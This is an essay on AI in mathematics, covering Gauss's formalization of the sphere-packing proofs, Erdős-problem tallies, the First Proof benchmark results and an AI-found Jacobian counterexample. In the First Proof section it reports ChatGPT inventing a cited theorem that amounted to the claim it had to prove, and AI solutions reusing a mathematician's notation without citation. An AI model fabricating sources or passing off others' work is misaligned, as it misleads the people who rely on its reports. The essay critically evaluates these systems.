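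In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, Venkatesh (2025) expects mechanical reasoning to change "not only how we do mathematics, but what it is". He speculates that mathematicians may drastically rewrite the concepts they use, but does not think that concepts will simply disappear. In his 2022 essay he imagined that today's mathematicians and those of the near future might barely understand one another. The early programs are weak evidence for a change on that scale. Most mathematicians did not start to think in resolution steps, and Robinson regretted that the two groups had gone separate ways. Inoue and colleagues repeatedly used their program to discover where they still needed a new configuration, which even suggests that computers can help people find structure.

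### Strategy and details

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales gave a score to each possible cluster of balls around a central one, and used extensive computation to show that no cluster scores better than those in the best packings. The Flyspeck project completed a formal verification of the proof in 2014. Gamburd stresses that a person had devised the strategy and could explain it to someone else, which remained true after the formal verification.

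Readers can understand the overall strategy of Hales's proof, or of Appel and Haken's, without having followed the details. EQP's proof has only eight steps, so readers can follow every detail, but they may still have no idea of the strategy. Avigad mentions programs that prove that a set of logical conditions has no solution. These proofs can run to terabytes, and readers may learn very little about either the strategy or the details. They may know how somebody turned the original problem into those conditions, but beyond that they know only that the program ruled out every possibility.

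Formal verification can check details that nobody has read, but it can't supply a missing strategy. Somebody has to rework the proof to find one, as Dahn did, or find a different proof. Even a clear strategy may leave a question open. Stewart knew how Appel and Haken's proof worked but still wanted to know why its cases came out right.

Knowing the strategy does make a proof much easier to repair. Shortly before the announcement in 1976, Appel's daughter Laurel checked 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but 50 herself. Those 50 took only five more days, because Appel and Haken knew what each configuration was for and could replace a bad one. If one of EQP's steps had been wrong, McCune might have had to run the search again.

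## The machine formalization of the sphere-packing theorems

People understood the sphere-packing theorems ten years before a machine formalized them. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that in eight dimensions no arrangement of equal balls is denser than one called E8. Within days she and four colleagues had solved the problem in 24 dimensions, where the densest arrangement is the Leech lattice. *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (Cohn, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) contains that proof. Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022. When an AI system formalized both proofs in early 2026, some of the people who had worked hardest to promote formal proof were dismayed.

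### Viazovska's magic function

A point in eight-dimensional space is a list of eight numbers, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between two points, as it does on a flat page. The centres of the balls in E8 are the points whose coordinates add up to an even number and are either all whole numbers or all whole numbers plus a half. One centre is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and two of its nearest neighbours are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½), both at a distance of √2. Balls of radius √2/2 therefore just touch, and they fill π⁴/384 of the space, about 25%.

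To show that no packing does better, Viazovska used a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. It uses a function f to set an upper limit on the density of every packing. If the balls have diameter 1, f must be zero or negative at every distance of 1 or more, and its Fourier transform f̂, which records how much of each wave f contains, must never be negative.

It is enough to consider packings that repeat in blocks of volume V, with N balls in each. For each ball in one block, add up the values of f at the distances from its centre to every centre in the packing, including itself. The N distances of zero contribute N × f(0), and the others contribute nothing positive, so the total is at most N × f(0). A classical identity, the Poisson summation formula, rewrites the same total in terms of f̂. None of the new terms is negative and one of them is N² × f̂(0)/V, so the total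 is at least that. Therefore

N/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0)

and no packing can have more than f(0)/f̂(0) balls per unit of volume.

In one dimension the balls are segments of length 1. Let f be a tent that has height 1 at zero and slopes down to 0 at distance 1 on either side. Then f̂(0) is the area under the tent, which is also 1, so there is at most one segment per unit of length. Segments laid end to end achieve this, so the limit is exact.

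To give an exact limit in eight dimensions, f has to be zero at every distance between centres in E8, since any negative value would leave a gap between the limit and the packing. A similar condition applies to f̂, and adjusting one function tends to spoil the other. Nobody found a suitable f for 13 years. Viazovska's construction, which Peter Sarnak called "stunningly simple, as all great things are", builds a "magic" function from two parts. The Fourier transform leaves one part unchanged and reverses the sign of the other, which let her control f and f̂ together. She made both parts from modular forms, the symmetric functions that also turned up in moonshine. When E8 is scaled so that the shortest distance between centres is √2, each part contains the factor sin²(πr²/2) at distances r greater than √2. This factor is zero exactly when r² is an even whole number, and the squared distances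 in E8 are 2, 4, 6 and so on.

### Two years and five days

Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne, met Viazovska after a talk about Lean in November 2023. According to the Sphere Packing Project's blog, he hoped to learn her proof by formalizing it with her. They began in early 2024, and a few colleagues soon joined them. They wrote a blueprint, a detailed informal plan that divides the proof into small steps, and formalized the main definitions. For the last step, they replaced Viazovska's argument with a more algebraic one by Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student, because it looked easier to formalize. In June 2025 they opened the project to volunteers, who later met for a weekly "packathon".

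The team welcomed AI. Hariharan used three language models to prove in Lean that it is enough to consider repeating packings. In autumn 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. told the team that its AI agent, Gauss, had filled 30 gaps in the code, including an integral they had struggled with for months. The company contributed some of these proofs and then stopped writing. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan in Pittsburgh and told him that Gauss had finished dimension 8.

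According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), Gauss finished formalizing the 8-dimensional proof in five days, when Hariharan's team had expected to need six more months. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, working from the published paper and building on the code for dimension 8. Together, the two proofs came to about 200,000 lines, a tenth the size of Mathlib, which more than 600 people had built since 2017. Hariharan's team checked that Gauss had not changed any definitions or added any axioms, and on 23 February the team and the company announced the result jointly.

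Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, remembers his doctoral student Hariharan arriving at his office door "looking pale" after hearing the news. Avigad accuses the company of working in secret for the sake of a splashy result, which a colleague calls "drive-by proving". He worried that an announcement would leave out almost two years of planning by people mostly at the start of their careers, and worried even more that the company would declare the project finished. Since nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem, he considered the formalization on its own "close to worthless". The volunteers had wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that others could use.

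In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. gave a different explanation of the silence. He said the company was too small to improve Gauss and help the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss and later tested the new version on dimension 8. He also said they had been too excited to think through the consequences and would be more careful in future. Hariharan told the magazine that part of the formalization had been planned as a student's undergraduate thesis.

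As Hariharan's adviser, Avigad had a stake in the dispute, but he also directs an institute that promotes AI in mathematics, and he acknowledges that the company then cooperated. Its announcement named the human team and credited their blueprint, and the company promised to help make the code usable. Poiroux and the team wrote a paper together, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026). Other mathematicians were less forgiving. When Han was due to speak that summer at a meeting on organizing mathematical knowledge, Michael Harris wrote in *this years nasem meeting*, on Silicon Reckoner, that the invitation was as if the FBI had asked Al Capone to discuss the future of policing.

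### General definitions and interfaces

Alex Kontorovich calls the work that remained canonization. In a passage that Bessis quotes, he defines it as turning a "local, one-off formalization" into mathematics that belongs in a library. The theorem about odd numbers can illustrate the difference. Here are some Lean statements about the sum of the first n odd numbers, without their proofs:

```
def oddSum (n : ℕ) : ℕ := ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1)

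-- one case
theorem oddSum_five : oddSum 5 = 25

-- general use
theorem oddSum_zero : oddSum 0 = 0
theorem oddSum_succ (n : ℕ) : oddSum (n + 1) = oddSum n + (2 * n + 1)
theorem oddSum_eq_sq (n : ℕ) : oddSum n = n ^ 2
```

If a larger proof needs only the sum of the first five odd numbers, `oddSum_five` is enough, and Lean can confirm it by adding. But anyone who needs the sum of the first twelve has to prove another theorem. The last three theorems hold for every n. They also form an interface, a set of basic facts that lets people use `oddSum` without looking at its definition. If a maintainer finds a better definition, only the proofs of these three theorems have to change, and everything built on them still works.

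It can be hard to decide how general a formalized result should be. Mathlib already had the Poisson summation formula, but only for sums over the integers. Bhavik Mehta explained in the discussion thread *Weekly Packathons @ CMU* (Hariharan, 2025) that the project needed it for grids in n dimensions, or perhaps for any lattice. A proof for eight dimensions would have been enough for Viazovska's theorem but would not have applied to the Leech lattice. The volunteers wanted to prove several general lemmas along the way because Mathlib could use them too.

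Gauss usually proved what the immediate goal required. Chris Birkbeck, one of the project's leaders, had another AI system list the new definitions in the dimension 8 code. In *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026), he reported that there were 161, mostly simple abbreviations, and that almost none had an interface. Kevin Buzzard replied that such abbreviations don't need one but arguably make the work harder, because proving anything about them means expanding them again. Birkbeck did find one interface, for the "cusp width", a number attached to certain groups of two-by-two matrices. Gauss's version allowed only matrices with whole-number entries, while Mathlib already had a definition for real entries.

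Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long in Gauss's code and separate proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Some lemmas were special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Gauss also proved that bending the path of a certain integral doesn't change its value, but only for the shapes in Viazovska's proof. The team would like to extend the argument to many more shapes.

Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who develops tools for Lean (and not the philosopher Danielle Macbeth), had made similar complaints about earlier AI systems in April 2025. Her talk, *Proofs and the tools they use* (Macbeth, 2025), began with a nightmare that Kontorovich had described in 2023, in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines that nobody can understand. She then compared AI-written proofs of competition problems with versions she had cleaned up by hand. One problem asks about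 whole numbers x and y with

y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517

This is the same as (3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507. The first factor is at least 1, so y² is at most 517 and y lies between −22 and 22. Macbeth stated that bound and let Lean check the 45 possible values of y. Much of the AI's proof was irrelevant, because the system did not understand how much Lean's automatic procedures could do.

Macbeth noted that developers had rewarded these systems only for finding proofs, not for finding good ones. She also doubted that trimming the proofs would be enough. The proofs she prefers have a few steps, each using a standard algorithm for a clearly defined task. People find such proofs easy to read but hard to write, so human code contains few of them for a system to learn from. Her examples of machine proofs were much smaller than the sphere-packing proofs and came from weaker systems, but the repetition and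 needless steps that Hariharan and colleagues describe are faults of the same kind.

### Massot's warning

*AI and formalization* (Baez 2026) reproduces a warning from Patrick Massot, a mathematician who had himself argued for formalization, that companies would turn the field into "a giant radioactive wasteland". Massot predicted that mathematicians would never get the improved understanding and accessibility they expected from formalization. He advised young people to choose "less shiny projects" that companies were less likely to destroy. Bessis uses the honor code to explain how this could happen. Math, Inc. had already received the credit for being first to formalize a theorem of this standing, so nobody could earn much credit by cleaning up the code.

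The code's later history supports Massot only in part. The day after the announcement, Hariharan's team decided never to merge in one piece Gauss's 60,000 lines for dimension 8 into their project. They invited volunteers to choose useful theorems, improve them and submit them in pieces of no more than 1,000 lines, with Gauss as a co-author. That would mean at least 60 pieces, and people would have to review each one. Two days later Poiroux reported that even splitting the code into three parts was difficult, because the parts depended on one another.

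People were still working on the project's code in April, but Hariharan and colleagues were still trying to establish how closely Gauss had followed the intended proof. The new definition they name as already in Mathlib, the function E₂, was written by people. In June, Morrison's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, part of a collection of problems for Lean, still left out the eight-dimensional theorem because the project was formalizing it separately. The Lean developers did reuse the human-written blueprint as an example in *Sphere Packing in R^8*.

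This project also had advantages that most would lack. One of its leaders was a Fields medallist, and the company had been publicly criticized and had promised to help. Massot's fear is more plausible for a theorem that attracts attention for a week and has no team ready to maintain it. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that machines can now establish correctness, which is the easier half of the work. Turning a correct proof into something others can build on takes years, and nobody pays for it directly.

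The recognition for formalizing a theorem first may be disappearing. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem around the start of September 2026, it "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Companies may therefore have less reason to race a team of volunteers, but that would not reward the volunteers for canonization.

### The case for ugly proofs

A correct proof is useful even if the code is ugly. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious prizes* argues that no team of referees could have checked these theorems in such detail. That extra certainty mattered little for Viazovska's proof, but it would matter a lot for a proof that experts doubted. An ugly formal proof is also a good starting point for a better one, because people can replace it a piece at a time and Lean immediately detects any change that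 breaks it. David Renshaw, who helped check Gauss's code, hoped that experts would write commentaries on it, as chess players had done for the games of the AI system AlphaZero.

The code for dimension 24 could easily end up in what Bessis calls "Mathslop", since Gauss wrote it without a human blueprint, but a theorem need not stay there. Tao (2026), in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, ranks formal code on a scale from "bare proof" up to "canonical" and expects some of the code at the intermediate levels to move up. Bare proofs are difficult to move up directly, though. By that standard, the dimension 8 code was already better than a bare proof in April, when Loeffler (2026), in *Formalizing modular forms*, judged its quality "not brilliant (but not terrible either)".

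AI may also clean up the code. At its peak the code for both theorems was 500,000 lines long, and Gauss itself cut it to 200,000. Bessis wrote in April that the ability of leading models to canonize proofs "barely exceed[s] zero", but canonizing a proof is harder than shortening it. Hariharan and colleagues found that even cutting the dimension 8 code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it. Models have improved a great deal since then. Birkbeck joked that an AI might not need interfaces, because it doesn't mind expanding definitions every time, but a person who wants to learn from the code would still need them.

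Someone also has to tell the AI what counts as clean. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman suggests accepting only changes that lower a score based on code length, style violations, the squared length of each proof and compile time. One proof of 100 symbols adds 10,000 to the squared part of the score, while ten proofs of 10 symbols add only 1,000, so the score favours splitting long proofs into lemmas. The blogger expects that the best-scoring code would be strange in unforeseen ways and that people would have to keep adjusting the formula.

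Shortening code can also remove useful mathematics. Gauss had proved a general theorem about modular forms that the blueprint included as a corollary, though the sphere-packing proof did not need it. Gauss then deleted the theorem during clean-up. Birkbeck, who wanted the result for Mathlib, mentioned that earlier versions had included it, and Poiroux restored it within the hour.

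## Problem lists as scoreboards

Mathematicians already knew that Viazovska's theorem was true before the AI system Gauss verified it. To show that AI can do new mathematics, a company needs problems that people have not solved, and the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left more than a thousand. A company can easily announce how many of them its system has solved, but finding a forgotten paper or answering a badly worded question adds as much to that count as having a new idea.

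### The Erdős problems

Erdős scattered his problems through decades of papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them in an online database, which listed 1,179 in February 2026, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (2026). Bloom hoped modern techniques would settle the more obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" (blog post quoted in Quanta Magazine, 2026). Erdős was sometimes ambiguous, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each problem.

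In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

Weil had misunderstood the label "open", which in the database meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. One person can't keep up with the literature on a thousand problems. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved", but mathematicians had settled some of these years earlier. The number of status changes was therefore never a count of new theorems, even when people did all the work.

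GPT-5's searches were still useful because, for Bloom's purpose, an old proof removes a problem from the list as well as a new one does. The searches also found an extreme case of what Bessis calls the Overhang, in which the unnoticed connection was between a problem and its own solution. Tao has since kept a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which separates new solutions from literature searches and from formalizations of known proofs.

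A new solution can also remain in the database without anyone knowing whether it is correct. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that such sites already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. He thinks many are likely to be correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to check them, and several of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to do so.

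### Two readings of Problem 124

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Problem 124 to Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, and it returned a complete proof in Lean. The proof was valid, but it settled an easier question than the one Erdős and three colleagues had posed in 1996.

The problem starts with some whole numbers, each at least 3, and a list of the powers of each. For 3, 4 and 7, the lists begin 3, 9, 27; 4, 16, 64; and 7, 49, 343. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each chosen number d, must add up to at least 1. In this example they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from the lists, with each entry used at most once.

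The two readings differ in whether each list also contains 1, which is d⁰. Suppose it does. Sorted together, the entries are

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, ...

With the three 1s we can make every number up to 3. Adding the entry 3 takes us to 6, adding 4 takes us to 10, and adding 7 takes us to 17. No gap appears as long as each new entry is at most one more than the sum of the earlier ones.

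This always holds. Let x be the next entry, and let dᵐ be the first power of d that is at least x. The smaller powers of d are all available, and they add up to

1 + d + ... + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1)

If we add this up over all the chosen numbers, the fractions 1/(d − 1) contribute at least 1, so the earlier entries total at least x − 1. This completes the proof for every whole number, not only the large ones.

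Without the 1s, the entries are 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on, and we can't make 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 or 15. Each list's total drops by 1, so with three lists the guarantee falls short by 3 and the argument no longer rules out gaps. Erdős and his colleagues proved that the gaps eventually stop for 3, 4 and 7, and conjectured a general result.

Their conjecture also requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor, which shows that they meant to exclude the 1s. If the chosen numbers were all even, every sum without the 1s would be even, and we could never reach an odd number. With the 1s, the condition is unnecessary. The wording in the database allowed the 1s, and Aristotle answered the question as worded.

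Lean could not have detected the mismatch, since the easier statement is true and the proof is correct. Somebody had to compare the statement with the 1996 paper. The episode helped Bloom's project somewhat by exposing a loose statement and settling one version of the problem. But adding this result to a tally of solved Erdős problems counts a half-page argument as equal to the conjecture. The tally also includes much harder problems, such as the 80-year-old Erdős conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

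### First Proof, February 2026

A fairer test would use clearly stated questions whose answers nobody could look up. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had already answered all ten, with proofs of about five pages each, but kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone with an AI system could try the questions.

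Avigad reports that the two commercial models the organizers tested themselves did poorly. AI companies did better with their own systems. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, and experts judged one of OpenAI's solutions "completely correct and also quite beautiful". Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI had five apparently correct solutions and that one of Aletheia's six was disputed. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu puts the total solved across all entries at between six and eight and notes that there was no official grading.

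The organizers also could not tell how much people had contributed to each solution. Some entries seemed to come from week-long conversations with mathematicians. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI acknowledges that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". A system that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. But somebody has to recognize the correct attempt, so the higher score partly measures that person's skill.

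Daniel Litt reviewed the results in his essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, named after Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that holds every possible book, most of them nonsense. Panidapu quotes his remark that the good solutions were among "an enormous amount of garbage". Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that he was nevertheless impressed and thought it very likely that the technology was "bigger than the computer". By September, Litt was writing in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions".

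Bessis relies on Litt's remark that the models keep going where people would stop to name a new object, and that remark also comes from this first batch. One mathematician complained to Scientific American that correct AI solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". These were impressions from a few solutions of uncertain authorship, so the next batch offered a better test.

### June 2026

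Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves for *First Proof Second Batch*. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten questions without human help. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each question. The other three systems, built by university teams, were harnesses, which are programs that call a public model many times and check its work.

Contributors had tested the candidate questions on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and the models had solved none of the final ten. The organizers also dropped two candidates that followed quickly from published results. This screening made the batch harder for AI than a random sample of research questions. But every question had a human proof of at most eight pages, which rules out a lot of research.

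Thirty specialists graded 39 solutions, which were identified only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. They could rate a solution essentially flawless, recommend minor or major revisions, or reject it. A verdict of essentially flawless or minor revisions counted as a pass.

| System | Passes | Of these, essentially flawless | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 6 | 2 | $3,186 |
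| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | $1,014 |

Technical faults corrupted part of Momus's run, and errors from OpenAI's servers kept ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6. Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass, but only three received a solution rated essentially flawless.

The organizers instructed referees to give any comprehensible, correct solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. A pass therefore means that the mathematics is right or easily repaired, and almost nothing else. That rule is sensible for a test of correctness, but it means that the "seven out of ten" people quote, by design, doesn't measure how well anybody could learn from the solutions.

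The contributors had recorded in advance how long their own solutions took, and the times show how unequal the ten problems were:

| Problem | Contributors' effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3–4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | two weeks, one-third time | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
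| 6, lattices | 4–5 months | 2 of 3 |

The list counts each problem once, however much work it took mathematicians to solve. Problem 6 took two mathematicians months of serious effort, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. Problem 4 took Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work, but no system solved it. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 cited a theorem from an earlier paper by Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. ChatGPT had invented it, and it was essentially the statement ChatGPT was supposed to prove.

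### What the referees found in the correct solutions

Problem 2 is about Möbius bands, made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and taping the ends together. If the strip is too short for its width, this is impossible without stretching the paper or letting it pass through itself. Richard Schwartz proved in a 2025 paper that the length must be more than √3 times the width, which settled a conjecture from 1977. For First Proof he changed the question so that nobody could apply his theorem directly. Each triangle in the strip may now change shape, as long as its edge on the boundary gets shorter and its other two edges get longer.

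Schwartz wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems passed, and all three followed his earlier proof. Two of them reused his labels T, B, D and H without citing the paper. The organizers wrote that a human submission like this would have been flagged for plagiarism. Adapting a proof to a different kind of map still takes some ability, and Avigad counts using an argument elsewhere as part of understanding it. ProofCouncil also found a construction with six triangles that surprised the referees, but most of the ideas in the three passes were Schwartz's.

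Problem 3 shows the opposite kind of result. Suppose we divide a prize of 1 into shares and toss a biased coin for each, so that you win each share with probability p and win p in total on average. The problem is to find every p for which the chance of winning at least p is always at least p, however we divide the prize. With a single share, the chance is exactly p. With two equal shares and p = 0.6, you need both, because one share gives you only 0.5. The chance of winning both is 0.36, which is less than 0.6, so the condition fails for p = 0.6.

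Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the question, suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but they proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their main idea was to connect it to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. According to the conjecture, if n numbers have a total of zero or more, then many groups of k of them do too, provided n is at least 4k. The conjecture is almost 40 years old and only partly solved, but Alexey Pokrovskiy's partial result was enough for very small p.

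ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It also proved it for fractions such as 2/7 and 2/9, which the contributors had not done and which appears to be new. Its central tool was a special case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture in slightly different notation. The contributors thought this was the one important observation, but ProofCouncil did not make it, and so never found Pokrovskiy's theorem, which would also have given it every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The proof still passed, with all three referees recommending minor revisions.

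The referees' comments on Problem 6 are similar to Litt's. One wrote that ChatGPT's solution followed the same strategy as the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another said that the UCLA harness tended to "just power through things". The referees did not know which system had written which solution, and they were reading solutions from newer models than Litt had, so their comments give his view independent support.

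There were exceptions. Problem 7 was to determine whether a certain space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a point within itself. It is not, which ProofCouncil proved by finding a case where the space is a sphere. Referees said most topologists would do it this way, and it gave a stronger result than the other systems' arguments because it identified the space instead of only showing that it was not contractible. On Problem 5, ProofCouncil found a different method from the human one and proved a stronger intermediate result. Even there, referees wanted an explanation of why the first lemma mattered before its proof.

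More often the solutions gave too much detail on routine steps and too little on the hard ones. Tao makes the same complaint about AI writing in general, and adds that polishing the text can make the problem worse. When human authors find a step difficult, they often leave signs of it, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show the reader where to slow down. If everything reads equally smoothly, the reader has to find the main idea without those signs.

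### Changing the names

Another way to investigate what a prover has grasped is to change the names in a problem and leave the mathematics alone. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model renames the variables and hypotheses of a Lean theorem. Applied to the theorem about odd numbers, it might produce this:

```
theorem sum_odds (u : ℕ) :
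    ∑ q ∈ Finset.range u, (2 * q + 1) = u ^ 2 := by
```

The original had n and i instead of u and q. Lean treats the two statements as the same. If a prover succeeds with one and consistently fails with the other, it is relying on something irrelevant to the theorem, perhaps because many proofs in its training data use n and i.

This version still contains many hints, since the theorem is called `sum_odds` and the library's names are unchanged. A harsher test would give every definition and lemma a meaningless name, so the prover would have to work out what each one does from the formal rules alone. A system that had only memorized which lemma names tend to occur together would then struggle.

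Renaming the terms in a problem can expose a prover that depends on familiar wording, but success after renaming is not a sign of understanding. McCune's program EQP did not use the meanings of terms, so renaming would not have affected it, and its proof of the Robbins conjecture is one of the least illuminating in this history. People would do much worse with meaningless names, as Scholze's long search for the word "diamond" suggests, but a mathematician who depends on good names may still understand the subject very well.

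### The defence of such tests

Mathematicians have good reasons to run tests like First Proof despite these limits. Tao points out that most public evidence about AI and mathematics suffers from reporting bias, because companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, costs and the number of attempts. The organizers of First Proof published every solution, including failed ones, along with referee reports and costs. According to Nature, the second batch was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

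In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, the mathematician Max Weinreich (2026) calls it absurd that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to fund a neutral evaluation of their own products, and notes that some of the money went to the referees as research grants. Blind grading makes it hard to favour one company over another, but it would not stop referees from being generous to AI in general. The published reports are a better safeguard, since any specialist can compare them with the solutions. They don't read like attempts to please a sponsor, and the result was unflattering enough for Scientific American to title its article *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

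That grade soon went out of date. On 14 October, First Proof (2026) announced that in the third batch ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra among other models, had solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Between them, the systems solved all ten. Jiang and colleagues warn against combining the batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The improvement in four months is still too large to dismiss.

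The new scoring also let referees give negative scores for wrong answers. In the second batch, a system lost no points for a wrong answer, even though specialists had to spend hours finding the error. Now a system could score higher by leaving a problem unanswered than by submitting a wrong answer. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered, and Jiang and colleagues count three passes for it.

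Referees scored exposition and attribution separately from correctness, so the "nine out of ten" figure does not reflect them. The results were much worse than for correctness. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for exposition.

Separate scores still fall far short of measuring understanding. Avigad's account suggests a possible measure. After a system had solved a problem, examiners could ask it to prove a variation, say where the argument would fail under a weaker assumption, or explain the main idea to a graduate student, who would then have to use it. First Proof asks only for one proof. Abouzaid and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can find good conjectures and definitions, which they consider at least as important as proving things.

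The design also excludes theorems that nobody has proved before, which is where people worry most about understanding. The contributors had already proved all ten theorems in each batch, in a few pages, so referees had a human explanation to compare with the machine's. Even with that help, it took 30 specialists to judge 39 short solutions. Referees would not have that help if an AI system proved something new.

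## AI results that mathematicians could rework and explain

In July 2026 an AI system settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem that nobody had solved. Its solution was a formula with no explanation. Mathematicians explained the formula within days and then used their explanation to build further examples. Of all the AI results of 2026, this one is the best evidence that people can come to understand something a machine found first.

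### The Jacobian conjecture

The conjecture is about maps whose outputs are polynomials in the inputs, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map can be undone by another polynomial map, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches a tiny region around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be undone locally. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere.

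In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. With one variable this is obvious, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. With more variables, decades of work produced partial results and several false proofs.

On 19 July 2026, during the World Cup final, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard wrote on X, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, whose idea it had been to try this problem. He also thanked his "other close friend fable", meaning Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, for working on it during the match. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* gives the length of the counterexample as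 216 characters. It sends a point (x, y, z), whose coordinates may be complex numbers, to the point with these three coordinates:

```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. School algebra is enough to check the three points. For the second point, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. By the next day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had checked the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and other people had posted checks in Lean.

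Alpöge did not explain how Fable had found the map. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Mathew as complaining of getting the "how" without the "why". He could see that the answer was correct, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

### Tao's explanation

On 20 July Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample on X, which he had also found using AI. The next day Tao (2026) published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* on his blog, What's new. He wanted to explain the map with little algebraic geometry and as few "miracles" as possible.

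At first sight, the formula depends on a great many cancellations. It has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term. All of them have to cancel, but each of the map's three components has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the formula.

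Tao starts from multiplication. If we multiply at + b by ct² + dt + e, we get the cubic

act³ + (ad + bc)t² + (ae + bd)t + be

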